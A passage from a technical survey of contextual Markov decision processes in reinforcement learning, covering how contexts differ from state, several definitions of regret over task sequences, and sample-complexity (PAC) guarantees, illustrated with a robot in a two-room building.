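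Separating the context from the state is still useful because it makes it easier for a modeller to add assumptions about what the context affects. In a building with 1,000 contexts, a robot designed to assume that movement doesn't depend on the context can predict its movements after trying only six combinations of place and action, instead of 6,000 combinations of context, place and action. A bound that doesn't depend on |C| needs an assumption that covers everything the context affects, including the rewards.

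Levy and Mansour (2022) give a more practical reason for the separation in *Optimism in Face of a Context*. A larger state space also makes the policy harder to represent, so they keep the state space small and treat the context as side information. A modeller could do the same inside a merged MDP by writing the policy as a function of two inputs, but this would restore the distinction between context and state.

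The distinction also helps to describe tests on new tasks. In Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, an agent usually trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. In the merged MDP, the other levels are states that the agent could not reach during training. Treating the level as a context separates a new level from an unexplored part of a familiar one. Kirk and colleagues caution that this structure alone almost certainly can't guarantee success on new levels, since one can construct contexts for which the training levels give no useful information.

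A modeller can even move chance events into the context. Kirk and colleagues point out that a simulated MDP with random transitions becomes deterministic if its context is the random seed, the number from which a computer generates all its "random" events. They choose not to model it this way because nobody controls such a seed in the real world. Whether the agent sees the seed also matters. For the painting machine with a clean object and two presses left, the expected reward was 5. If the operator could read the seed, they would paint only when painting was going to succeed, and the expected reward would be 0.8 × 7 = 5.6.

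### Contexts that depend on what the agent does

In the 2015 model, the context influences every transition in a task, but nothing that happens in the task can influence the context. Tennenholtz and colleagues allow such influence, because the users of a recommendation system change in response to what it shows them. They may come to trust the system, or gradually stop noticing its advertisements.

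In their dynamic contextual MDP, the agent takes an action, and the environment then draws a context with probabilities that can depend on the whole history of the task. The current state, the action and this context determine the reward and the probabilities for the next state. Contexts therefore influence later states and can themselves depend on earlier states and actions.

If the next context depends only on the latest state, action and context, then the pair of state and context is again the state of an ordinary MDP. Its pieces may now be connected, because the context can change. A longer dependence is harder to handle, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the task. Tennenholtz and colleagues therefore study a "logistic" version, in which the past affects the context only through a vector of running scores:

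σ_{h+1} = alpha × σ_h + f_h(s_h, a_h, x_h).

Here x_h is the context at step h, f_h is the unknown effect of the latest events, and alpha, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old effects fade. A context with a higher score is more likely to come next. In one example, the score is a user's engagement with a system that asks for film ratings. Each question changes that engagement, which affects whether the user answers the next one.

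They prove that an agent that knows s and σ can ignore the rest of the history. This is another reduction to an MDP, with σ in place of the context, but σ can take exponentially many values. The useful result is a regret bound that relies on the assumed form of the scores and grows with √K and only polynomially with the length of the task.

They also tested a practical version of their algorithm on simulated users built from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, with tasks of 300 steps. The new algorithm earned more reward than MuZero, the general planning algorithm it was based on, and its advantage grew as alpha approached 1. A version of MuZero given the last 30 observations did best only when alpha was 0.1. This makes sense because at an alpha of 0.99, the last 30 steps have only about a quarter of the total weight of a long history. The simulated users followed the logistic model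 exactly, so the experiment shows that using the right structure helps when it is present, but not whether real viewers behave this way.

### When is a context better called state?

Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence: The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, objects more broadly to fixed contexts and proposes classifying contexts by their origin. "Allogenic" contexts, such as gravity, the weight of a load and the layout of a map, come from the environment, and the agent can't influence them. They mostly stay constant but occasionally change abruptly. "Autogenic" contexts come from the agent's own behaviour or internal condition, such as its battery level or the wear on its motors, and tend to change gradually. The original definition covers only the allogenic kind. The paper includes no experiments, so it is not yet known whether agents learn better when their designers separate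 the two.

The categories are also not clear-cut. Biedenkapp's example of an abrupt allogenic change is a robot that steps off a paved path onto grass to let a pedestrian pass. But the friction changes because the robot moved, as with the tiles and the carpet, so the map of surfaces can be the context and the robot's position can be part of the state.

In an appendix, Biedenkapp accepts that whether a context counts as allogenic or autogenic depends on the point of view. Other agents are an allogenic context for a learner if they follow a fixed plan, and an autogenic one if they react to the learner. A goal set by a robot's high-level planner can also be classified either way. The goal is given to the part of the robot that moves the legs, but the robot as a whole chooses it.

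A workable rule is to treat a variable as part of the state if the agent's actions can change it enough during a task to affect which action is best. Battery level usually meets this test. The can-collecting robot, for example, would never have a reason to recharge if it treated its charge as fixed. But if a task uses only one per cent of the battery, the charge at the start can reasonably serve as a context.

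Even if motor wear hardly changes during one task, treating it as context can mislead over a lifetime of tasks, because it depends on how the robot behaved in all the earlier ones. The contexts are then no longer independent draws from D, and a robot that maximises its reward in each task separately has no reason to spare its motors.

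## How is regret defined over a sequence of tasks?

Regret over a sequence of tasks is the total reward of an ideal agent, called the comparator, minus the learner's total reward over the same sequence. The comparison is useful because a lifetime reward of 400, for example, is hard to judge without knowing how much the agent could have earned. Papers use the same subtraction but different comparators, and with some comparators even the best possible learner appears to fail.

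### The standard definition

Suppose that the learner sees the context before each task. Let V^π(c) be the expected total reward of policy π on a task with context c, and let V*(c) be the highest value that any policy can reach on that task. If the learner follows policy π_k on task k, its regret over K tasks is

R(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ V*(c_k) − V^{π_k}(c_k) ].

*No-regret Exploration in Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Modi and Tewari, 2019) uses this definition for problems such as planning drug treatment for a stream of patients. The comparator follows the best policy for each patient, which may differ between patients. The formula refers only to the contexts that occur, so it needs no task distribution. Modi and Tewari let an adversary choose the contexts, which means any regret guarantee has to hold for every possible sequence.

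When contexts do come from a distribution D, one can average over the draw instead:

R_D(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} E_{c∼D}[ V*(c) − V^{π_k}(c) ].

Qian, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2024) use this version in *Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*. They note that, with high probability, regret on the actual contexts exceeds this version by at most a multiple of √K, because the contexts are drawn at random. For example, a robot that always goes left in the two-room building loses either 0 or 5 on each task. Its expected total regret over 100 tasks is 250, and the random draw of tasks gives the total a standard deviation of 25.

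Hallak and colleagues subtract the reward that the learner actually received, rather than the expected value of its policy, so chance events within a task also affect regret. With a clean object and two presses left, the operator of the painting machine can expect 5 at best, but receives 7 if the painting succeeds and −3 if it fails. Even with perfect play, the regret on each object is therefore −2 or 8. The average is 0, but the total over K objects has a standard deviation of 4√K, or 40 for 100 objects. Using the policy's expected value removes this noise.

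The papers also use different names and units. Qian and colleagues call regret averaged over D the "pseudo-regret", while *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* uses that name for regret on the actual contexts. That paper also counts losses instead of rewards, so it subtracts in the opposite order. It allows a loss of up to 1 on every step, whereas Qian and colleagues limit the total reward of a task to 1. A regret of 100 in the two-room building, where a task can earn up to 5, would be 20 in Qian and colleagues' units.

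| Work | Its letter for the number of tasks | Learner's score | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallak and colleagues | H | Reward received | Actual |
| Modi and Tewari | K | Expected reward | Actual, possibly adversarial |
| *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* | T | Expected loss | Actual, and also averaged over D |
| Qian and colleagues | T | Expected reward | Averaged over D |

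### Sublinear regret

Regret is sublinear if R(K)/K, the average regret per task, goes to zero as K grows. For example, a regret of 10√K is 100 after 100 tasks and 1,000 after 10,000, so the average falls from 1 per task to 0.1. The learner eventually earns almost as much per task as the comparator. Kumar and colleagues call this vanishing regret, and observe that people regard an agent that has reached this point as essentially "done" with learning.

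If regret is linear, the average regret per task doesn't approach zero. A learner that loses 1 on every task has a regret of 100 after 100 tasks, like the learner above, but after 10,000 tasks its regret is 10,000. The total after a single number of tasks therefore can't show whether a learner is improving.

### Four robots and three comparators

Over 100 tasks in the two-room building, with gamma equal to 1, the informed robot earns 500 because it knows each task's context from the start. The best an uninformed robot can do is guess and correct, which earns 400 on average. Always going left earns 250.

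A fourth robot sees a label, A or B, at the start of each task but doesn't know which room each label stands for. When it first sees a label it has to guess, and half the time it guesses wrong and loses 2. It loses 1 per label on average, or about 2 in all. If it also reasons that the two labels must stand for different rooms, it loses only 1 in all on average.

| Robot | Average reward, 100 tasks | Regret against the informed robot | Regret against the best uninformed robot | Regret against the best context-blind policy |
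|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 500 | 0 | −100 | −250 |
| Learns the labels | 498 | 2 | −98 | −248 |
| Guesses and corrects | 400 | 100 | 0 | −150 |
| Always goes left | 250 | 250 | 150 | 0 |

A negative number means that the robot beat the comparator. Changing the comparator shifts every number in a column by the same amount, so the robots always rank in order of lifetime reward. The choice of comparator does affect how regret grows with the number of tasks. Against the informed robot, the regret of the robot that learns the labels stops growing at about 2, while the regret of the robot that guesses and corrects grows by 1 per task. Against the best uninformed robot, guessing and correcting has a regret of 0 for any number of tasks.

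If contexts come independently from D, an uninformed learner's regret against the informed comparator has two parts:

K × (informed value − best uninformed value) + regret against the best uninformed agent.

In the building, the first part is K × (5 − 4). No learner can reduce it, because it comes from information the agent lacks. The second part depends on how well the agent learns. Suppose a robot always goes left for 10 tasks and then discovers that it can guess and correct. It earns 25 on those 10 tasks instead of 40, so its regret after 100 tasks is 100 + 15 = 115, of which only the 15 is due to slow learning.

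This explains why Hallak and colleagues state that regret in their setting will always be linear in the number of tasks. Their learner loses some reward in each new task until it identifies the hidden context, while their comparator knows the context at once. "Always" is slightly too strong, because the loss could disappear if the environment chose the same context every time, if one policy were best in every context, or if the robot could see through a window which room gives the reward. But when contexts vary unpredictably and the learner loses reward while identifying them, even the best learner has linear regret. For instance, if the left room gave the reward in 90 per cent of tasks, a robot that tried it first would still lose an average of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per task.

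### Comparators for a hidden context

For cases with a prior distribution over contexts, Hallak and colleagues suggested a different comparator: the agent that solves the resulting partially observable problem. They left a better definition of regret to future research. *RL for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2021) adopted this kind of comparator. Its V* is the highest average reward that any policy can achieve by choosing actions from the history of the task without seeing the context. In the building example, V* is 4.

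Because this policy can be too hard to compute, Kwon and colleagues lower the standard to what a given planning algorithm can guarantee:

R(K) = Σ_{k=1}^{K} [ ρ_1 × V* − ρ_2 − V^{π_k} ].

Here V^{π_k} is the average reward of the learner's policy over all contexts, ρ_1 is the fraction of the best value that the planner guarantees, and ρ_2 is a fixed shortfall subtracted from it. One approximate planner divides the possible beliefs about the context into a grid with spacing ε, which gives ρ_1 = 1 and ρ_2 = εH². With ε = 0.01 and five steps per task, ρ_2 is 0.25, so the standard in the building falls to 3.75 per task. Guessing and correcting would then have a regret of −25 over 100 tasks. This definition avoids counting the planner's limits as failures of learning, but papers that use different planners measure regret against different standards.

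Kwon and colleagues also allow the best context-blind policy, which they call memoryless, as the comparator. With M equally likely contexts and no negative rewards, it earns at least 1/M of what the best uninformed agent earns. A context-blind agent can earn this much by following, in every task, the best policy for the context in which an informed agent can earn the most. That policy fits one task in M on average, and the best uninformed agent can't average more than an informed agent earns in that context. In the building, the guarantee is 4/2 = 2 per task, and always going left earns 2.5. With 100 contexts, the guarantee is only 1 per cent of the best uninformed value, so an agent could beat this comparator and still perform badly.

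*Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) considers agents that learn each task's context only in hindsight, and points out that revealing the context at a different time changes the optimal policy and its value. The robot can earn 5 if somebody names the paying room before the task, but still only 4 if they name it afterwards, because the next task has a new context. Hearing it afterwards may help the robot learn how the building works, though.

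A fair test of learning therefore uses a comparator that knows the rules of the environment but gets the same information about the context as the learner, at the same time. The informed comparator is still useful for measuring how much the designers would gain by telling the agent its context. In the building, a sign that the robot can read would be worth up to 1 unit of reward per task to them.

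### What the total leaves out

Even a comparator with the same information as the agent may have an unfair advantage, because it may have unlimited memory and computing power. Kumar and colleagues argue that limits on computation can make regret persist even in an environment that never changes. If the building uses 1,000 equally common labels instead of two, and a robot can remember what only 10 of them mean, it has to guess on 99 per cent of tasks. It loses about 0.99 per task, so its regret grows linearly with the number of tasks, even though it may be using its memory as well as possible.

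The usual definitions don't account for computation either. The running time of Kwon and colleagues' approximate planner can grow exponentially with the number of contexts, but the learner's regret doesn't include this time.

Total regret also doesn't show how the losses are distributed over tasks. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives the example of drug treatment, where a few severe complications can add up to the same regret as many minor side effects. The paper adds that an algorithm with an optimal regret guarantee could still give infinitely many patients the worst possible treatment.

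Regret can grow slowly even if an agent never stops failing, as long as the failures become rare enough. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that chooses the worse of two options on steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically. An informed robot that earned nothing on the tasks with those numbers would fail completely 14 times in 10,000 tasks and 20 times in a million. Its regret after a million tasks would be 100. The robot that guesses and corrects reaches the same regret after only 100 tasks, but it never loses more than 2 on any of them. For a patient, frequent small losses could be much safer than rare complete failures. Dann and colleagues distinguish these patterns by counting the tasks on which the loss exceeds a given size, which is a measure of sample complexity.

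### Regret with discounting

Regret changes little if discounting restarts with each task. V* and V^π become discounted values, and each task still has the same weight. At gamma = 0.99, a robot that guesses and then corrects itself gets 0.995 less reward per task than the informed robot, compared with 1 less without discounting.

If discounting continues through the whole lifetime, the loss on task k has weight Gamma^(k−1), where Gamma is about 0.951 as before. Over an endless life, guessing and correcting then has a discounted regret of 0.995/(1 − 0.951), or about 20.3, and learning the labels has a discounted regret of about 1.9. The informed robot collects a total discounted reward of 100, so no robot's regret can exceed 100. Every agent's regret is therefore finite, and the distinction between linear and sublinear regret no longer applies.

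*Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025) defines discounted regret as the average value of an informed agent minus that of an uninformed one. In its example, the agent tosses one of two biased coins at each step without knowing which is better. The coins never change, so this is a single endless task with a hidden context. In this example, a higher gamma increases both the reward and the regret, because the agent has more time to collect rewards and also to miss some by not knowing which coin is better. Even the optimal uninformed policy has positive regret, so positive regret doesn't mean the agent made a mistake.

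Discounting also restores some information about when losses occur, and can reverse a ranking. Of the three earlier robots, one always guesses and corrects, one learns to read the sign after 10 tasks, and one learns after 30. Relative to a robot that could always read, their undiscounted regrets over 100 tasks are 100, 50 and 150. With gamma = 0.99 throughout the lifetime, their regrets are 20.2, 39.5 and 77.9, and the robot that never learns to read now has the lowest.

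An agent that maximises discounted reward may therefore be right to accept linear undiscounted regret. Leike and colleagues give an example with n + 1 levers. The first always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If ε is less than (1 − gamma)/(2 − gamma), the best discounted strategy is to always pull the first lever. At gamma = 0.99, this holds for ε = 0.009. With 100 unknown levers, an agent that searches for the best one loses about 50 in reward before finding it. An agent that never searches loses 0.009 per pull, so its regret is lower for more than 5,500 pulls, but then becomes higher and keeps growing.

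Simpler bandit problems give similar results. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, recounts proofs that an agent playing optimally under discounting may never learn which option is better. It adds that this happens only with discounting. Designing an agent for discounted reward and then testing it for sublinear regret therefore means using two different goals.

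### One unbroken life

Discounted problems without separate tasks need yet another definition, because the learner and the comparator may soon be in different states. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) moves the comparator to the learner's state at every step:

R(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [ V*(s_t) − V_t^π(s_t) ].

V*(s_t) is the highest possible discounted reward from the current state onward, and V_t^π(s_t) is the discounted reward the learner will earn from there, including any later improvement. *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023) replaces V_t^π(s_t) with the value of the learner's current policy, as if the learner would keep that policy forever. A learner that is about to improve has higher regret under this definition.

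Under both versions, a disaster can add little regret. If a robot falls down a stairwell where it can neither earn anything nor get out, V* is 0 from then on. The fall itself adds to regret, but later steps add nothing, because no policy could do better from there. Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, divide the total discounted loss into losses before a given time, the loss from having reached a worse state by then, and the "residual regret" still to come. The agent can still control only the residual regret. After the robot falls, its residual regret is zero, and almost all of the loss comes from the worse state it has reached.

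Liu and Su (2020), in *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, compare the learner's actual rewards with a discounted standard:

R_gamma(T) = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} [ (1 − gamma) × V*(s_t) − r_t ].

The factor 1 − gamma converts a discounted total into a reward per step. As gamma approaches 1, regret is measured against the best long-run average reward. Liu and Su object that this standard can be unreasonable for a short life. In their example, an agent starts in a region with rewards between 0 and 1, separated from a region with rewards between 2 and 3 by N states that each give a reward of −1. An agent with no more than N steps to live should stay where it is, but the best long-run average reward is in the second region. A lower gamma makes the comparator more short-sighted, which suits a shorter life.

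In a contextual MDP, a robot that ends one task in the stairwell starts the next one back in the hall. The learner and the comparator begin each task in the same situation, so regret can be defined as the sum of their differences in reward over the tasks. This requires that the learner's behaviour doesn't influence which tasks come next. If a robot breaks a glass and its next task is to clean it up, a more careful robot would not have been given that task, so there would be no common sequence of tasks on which to compare the two.

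## How is sample efficiency defined?

Sample efficiency measures how much experience a learner needs before it does well enough, whereas regret measures how much reward it loses. "Well enough" is defined by a tolerance ε, the amount by which the learner may fall short of the optimum, and a probability δ with which it may fall short by more than ε. Researchers call such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012) traces the term to a 1984 paper on classification and explains that some slack is needed because no algorithm can be certain which policy is optimal after a finite amount of experience.

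Definitions differ in what they count as experience, and in when the learner has to do well.

### Tasks needed to find a good policy

Levy and Mansour (2022), in *Learning Efficiently Function Approximation for Contextual MDP*, count the tasks an agent has to practise on before it can output a good context-aware policy. The agent sees each context, which comes from D. After K tasks it outputs a rule π̂ that gives a policy for every context, including contexts it has never met. The sample complexity is the number of tasks K after which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

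E_{c∼D}[ V*(c) − V^π̂(c) ] ≤ ε.

Rewards during practice don't matter. Levy and Mansour call a learner sample-efficient if K is at most polynomial in |S|, |A|, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). They also let the shortfall exceed ε by a multiple of αH, where α is the error of the best function in the class that the learner searches. α is 0 under realizability.

Their method reduces the problem to supervised learning, in which a program fits a function to examples with known answers. For a given state and action, the reward is an unknown function of the context. Given a list of contexts and the rewards the agent received in them, a regression oracle can find the best-fitting function.

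Collecting the list is harder, because the agent must reach a state to record a reward there. If the context affects only the rewards, the agent can work forward through the task. It uses what it knows about the early steps to compute a policy that reaches a chosen state as often as possible and tries each action there. It ignores states that no policy reaches often, since they can add little to the total reward.

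If the context also affects the transitions, this procedure gives biased examples. For instance, if older patients rarely reach a certain stage of a treatment, the examples from that stage mostly describe younger patients. Levy and Mansour therefore fit one function per time step across all states, with the context, state and action as inputs. They also use regression to predict the next state, labelling the state that the agent reached with 1 and every other state with 0. Given a new context, the learner assembles the predicted MDP and computes its best policy.

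Ignoring logarithms, one version of the method needs d × ε^−3 × H^5 × |S|^5 × |A|^3 tasks if only the rewards depend on the context, and d × ε^−6 × H^9 × |S|^11 × |A|^2 if the transitions do too. In the second case, the probability of failure is also larger, at δ + ε/5. The number d measures how flexible the class of functions is. For linear functions of five patient measurements, d is about five. Neither formula contains |C|, the number of contexts, but d equals |C| if the learner allows every possible function of the context.

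These bounds prove that polynomial learning is possible, but they are too large to usefully predict how many tasks a learner needs. For three states, two actions and five steps, as in the two-room building, the second formula gives more than a trillion times d/ε^6 tasks. The lower bounds that Levy and Mansour mention grow only with d/ε² and with |S||A|/ε², and Levy and Mansour leave the gap between the upper and lower bounds as an open problem.

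### Steps on which the agent falls short

An agent with a single unbroken life has no practice period after which it could output a policy. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, therefore counts the steps on which the agent's prospects are clearly worse than they could be:

N_ε = Σ_{t=0}^{∞} 1[ V*(s_t) − V_t^A(s_t) > ε ].

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. V_t^A(s_t) is algorithm A's expected discounted reward from step t onward, including any later improvement. The "sample complexity of exploration" is a number that N_ε exceeds with probability at most δ. The formal statement in *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) requires the same number to work for every MDP of a given size and every starting state.

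Kakade proves that the number of such steps is limited even if the agent runs for ever. The proof uses an algorithm that calls a state "known" once the agent has tried every action there m times. The agent plans in an optimistic model, in which known states behave as observed and every unknown state gives the highest possible reward for ever. The best plan in this model either earns nearly the optimal reward in the real MDP or has a fair chance of soon reaching an unknown state, so the agent never has to decide whether to explore. It can visit unknown states at most m|S||A| times before it knows them all, so the bound on its mistakes doesn't depend on how long it runs.

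Kakade's upper bound grows with |S|²|A|, the number of transition probabilities, while the lower bound grows only with |S||A|. The gap suggested that an agent can act well without an accurate model of all the transitions. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gave upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors.

The count of mistakes has the same limitation as discounted regret. As Kakade points out, the agent acts nearly optimally only from the states it happens to visit, so the robot in the stairwell makes no more mistakes.

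For tasks of fixed length, one can count whole tasks instead of steps. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2020) presents this count alongside the number of tasks an agent needs before it stops and outputs a policy. *The Online Coupon-Collector Problem and Its Application to Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2015) applies Kakade's count to agents that face a sequence of tasks.

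### Samples before and after the question

Some agents can practise in a simulator both before deployment and when making a decision. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. Pla and colleagues therefore measure sample complexity with two budgets, one for each stage. They compare the trade-off between them to sorting a list, which takes time once but makes every later search faster.

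Their model, in which the agent sees a fresh context from D before every action, is the tuple (S, C, A, P, R, D, gamma) in the notation used here. A query is a pair (s, c), and the learner has to say what to do there. It may take n samples before it sees the query and m more afterwards. Each sample is either a context from D or a next state for a state, action and context of the learner's choice. The rewards are known. For every query, the learner's policy π̂ must satisfy

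P( V*(s, c) − V^π̂(s, c) > ε ) ≤ δ.

This is stricter than Levy and Mansour's condition, which concerns only the average over contexts.

The learner can avoid any dependence on |C| by averaging the value over contexts. Let V̄(s) be the average of V*(s, c) over contexts drawn from D. Since the next context is a fresh draw, the future after reaching state s′ is worth V̄(s′) on average, whatever the current context is. The Bellman equation becomes

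V̄(s) = E_{c∼D}[ max over a of ( R_c(s, a) + gamma × Σ P_c(s′ | s, a) × V̄(s′) ) ].

The learner now has to estimate |S| numbers instead of |S||C|. It can estimate the expectation from a random sample of contexts, and the sample doesn't need to be larger when there are more contexts.

In the version of the two-room building where a coin toss before each step decides which room gives a reward, V̄ is 6.90 for the hall and 6.55 for either room when gamma is 0.9. If the robot is in the left room and sees that the right room will give the reward, staying is worth 0.9 × 6.55 = 5.90 and returning to the hall is worth 0.9 × 6.90 = 6.21, so it should return to the hall. With a thousand different reward rules instead of two, the robot would still need only three averages.

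This use of V̄ doesn't work when the context lasts for a whole task. If the left room gives a reward now and will keep giving it, future rewards depend on the current context, and V̄ no longer describes them. Pla and colleagues leave contexts that are correlated over time to future work, so their result's independence from |C| does not carry over to the 2015 model.

### What the two budgets cost

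If the transition probabilities are known and only D is unknown, the cost up to logarithmic factors is

n = (1 − gamma)^−3 × ε^−2 and m = 0.

For gamma = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, this means sampling 10³ × 100 = 100,000 contexts in advance and none afterwards. Total discounted rewards here can be as high as 10, so a tolerance of 0.1 is one per cent of the maximum. With the same ε, the number of contexts rises to 100 million at gamma = 0.99. The algorithm halves its error in each round, so when gamma is 0.9 it takes seven rounds to get from 10 to below 0.1. In each round it makes one careful estimate from many contexts and then estimates only small corrections to it, which need fewer contexts.

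Pla and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better. Their proof uses a choice between two states, each of which gives a reward of 1 per step until a certain context makes the agent leave. A change of Δ in how often the contexts occur changes the values by about Δ/(1 − gamma)². With gamma = 0.9, Δ has to be about 0.001 to change the values by the tolerance of 0.1. Detecting that change takes about (1 − gamma)/Δ² = 100,000 contexts.

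If the transition probabilities are also unknown, the learner needs samples after the query too, because it may never have seen the query's context. The number of samples it needs then depends on the question. The last two columns use γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, three states and two actions, and again omit constants and logarithms.

| Question about (s, c) | Samples before, n | Samples after, m | n in the example | m in the example |
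|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good is a given policy? | \|S\|(1 − gamma)^−3 ε^−2 | (1 − gamma)^−2 ε^−2 | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| How good is the best policy? | \|S\|²\|A\|(1 − gamma)^−4 ε^−2 | \|A\|(1 − gamma)^−2 ε^−2 | 18 million | 20,000 |
| Which action should the agent take? | \|S\|²\|A\|(1 − gamma)^−4 ε^−2 | \|A\|(1 − gamma)^−3 ε^−2 | 18 million | 200,000 |

Answering questions about the best policy takes more samples in advance because the learner has to take a maximum over noisy estimates, and the largest is often too high by luck. Correcting this bias takes extra data. Choosing an action takes more samples at the query than estimating a value does, because small errors in the choices at later steps add up. The samples for one query don't help with the next, so an agent that keeps meeting new pairs of state and context has to draw m new samples each time. Sampling at each query is only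 practical with a fast simulator that can start from the agent's current situation.

With few contexts, the method needs more samples than merging the contexts into the state of an ordinary MDP. Pla and colleagues cite a standard rate of |S||A|(1 − gamma)^−3 ε^−2 samples for an ordinary MDP. At that rate, merging the building's two contexts into the state takes 1.2 million samples in advance and none at the query. The method takes 18 million in advance, which is fewer than merging requires only when there are more than |S|/(1 − gamma) = 30 contexts.

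Pla and colleagues also prove that, for choosing an action, n/|C| + m must be at least of order (1 − gamma)^−3 ε^−2 in the worst case. A learner can thus use about 100,000 samples per query, or about 100,000 per context in advance. Their pair of budgets for evaluating a given policy matches the lower bounds. The smallest advance budget for the other two questions is still unknown.

### From regret to sample complexity

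In a single MDP, a sample-complexity bound follows almost directly from a regret bound. If an agent's regret over K tasks is at most B√K, then a policy picked at random from its K policies has an expected shortfall equal to the average regret per task, which is at most B/√K. This bound equals ε when K = B²/ε². The usual B = √(H³|S||A|) gives K = |S||A|H³/ε². The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the same rate for ordinary MDPs.

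When contexts vary, averaging policies no longer works. Suppose the context determines which doors in the building are locked. The policy from task 17 suits the doors that were open in that task, and the regret on that task measures only how well the policy did there. In a new task, the robot may try to go through a locked door if it follows that policy.

Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Tighter Regret Bounds for Contextual Action-Set Reinforcement Learning*, repair the argument for problems of this type. In their setting, every task has the same transition probabilities and the same known rewards. The context determines which actions are available in each state at each step, and where the task is likely to start. The agent sees all this before it acts. For example, a robotic arm may have lost the use of a joint, or a shop may have sold out of some items it usually recommends.

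Their algorithm pools the data from all tasks into one estimate of the transition probabilities. Before each task it plans backwards from the last step, using only the available actions and adding a bonus to those it has rarely tried. With L possible contexts, its regret is at most of order

√(|S||A|H³K × log L),

up to further logarithms, even if an adversary chooses the contexts. If they are random draws that don't depend on the agent's behaviour, one can imagine that the environment drew all K of them before the first task. At most K contexts then matter, and log L becomes log K. The rate is therefore the same as for an ordinary MDP.

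An earlier bound for this problem had an extra term of |S|²|A|H⁴. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per task, that term is 5 million, and it exceeds the main term until the agent has faced 500 million tasks.

To get from regret to sample complexity, Chen and Zhang average the agent's rules for making policies instead of the policies themselves. Let Π_k be the rule that turns any context into a policy, using the data from before task k. Because the data are about transitions that all contexts share, the agent can apply this rule to a context it has never seen. The context of task k is a fresh draw from D, so the expected loss on that task equals the average loss of Π_k over D. With high probability, the total over all tasks satisfies

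Σ_{k=1}^{K} E_{c∼D}[ V*(c) − V^{Π_k(c)}(c) ] ≤ 3 × R(K) + H × log(1/δ).

Dividing the regret by K gives the average shortfall of a rule picked at random, and about |S||A|H³/ε² tasks are again enough. This conversion requires every context to come from the same distribution D. A regret bound against an adversary doesn't limit the shortfall on the next context, because the adversary can choose one unlike any before.

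Chen and Zhang tested the algorithm on an example with the sizes just given, two contexts and 20,000 tasks. It had less regret than an algorithm that learned which actions were available only when it reached each state, and less than one that ignored the restrictions. For a tolerance of 1, a tenth of the highest possible total, the formula without constants gives 50,000 tasks. But the constants are large, and the proof gives a non-trivial guarantee only for more than 40,000 × |S||A|H tasks, which is 20 million here. The algorithm therefore did much better in this test than the theory guarantees.

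### How the definitions disagree

For example, suppose three robots can each earn up to 5 per task, with a tolerance of ε = 0.1. The first earns nothing for 100 tasks while it explores, and then acts perfectly. The second earns nothing for 10 tasks, and then keeps a policy that earns 0.08 less than the best possible on every task. The third also earns nothing for 10 tasks and then acts perfectly, except in a context that comes up in 1% of tasks, where it always earns nothing.

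| Robot | Tasks until its average loss over D is within 0.1 | Tasks with a loss above 0.1, out of 10,000 | Regret over 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores for longer | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Settles early | 10 | 10 | about 850 |
| Fails in a rare context | 10 | about 110 | about 550 |

The robot that explores for longer needs the most practice but has the lowest regret. The robot that settles early looks best on both measures that count tasks, but its regret keeps growing. The robot that fails in a rare context meets Levy and Mansour's condition after 10 tasks, because its average loss is only 0.05. It never stops making mistakes by Kakade's standard, and it would fail Pla and colleagues' condition for any query in the rare context. If the contexts are types of patient, the average doesn't show that one group always gets a useless treatment. A fourth robot could practise entirely in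 a simulator and make no mistakes in the building, however many samples it used.

Dann and colleagues observe that many algorithms with PAC guarantees are designed to stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the optimum. If the number of mistakes grows as 1/ε², choosing ε to suit a known number of tasks K gives a regret bound of order K^(2/3) instead of √K. For a million tasks, K^(2/3) is 10,000 and √K is 1,000.

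The conflict between the two goals is partly unavoidable. Dann and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have both sublinear expected regret and a finite bound on its mistakes in every problem, even when it only chooses between two levers. Suppose that lever A pays with probability 0.6 and lever B with probability 0.5. To limit its mistakes at a small tolerance, the algorithm must eventually stop choosing B. But if B actually paid with probability 0.7, an unlucky start could produce the same results. The algorithm might then stop choosing the better lever permanently, which makes its expected regret linear.

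Dann and colleagues propose a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which requires a bound on the number of mistakes to hold for all values of ε at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. An algorithm that meets it can't stop improving at a fixed tolerance, and with high probability its policies converge to the optimum. The usual optimistic algorithms don't meet it because their bonus for rarely tried actions grows with the total number of tasks, so they return to bad actions infinitely often. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a bonus that depends only on how often the agent has tried the action. With high probability, its regret grows with √K. This doesn't contradict the result about the levers, since UBEV may still fail forever with probability δ, so its expected regret can be linear.

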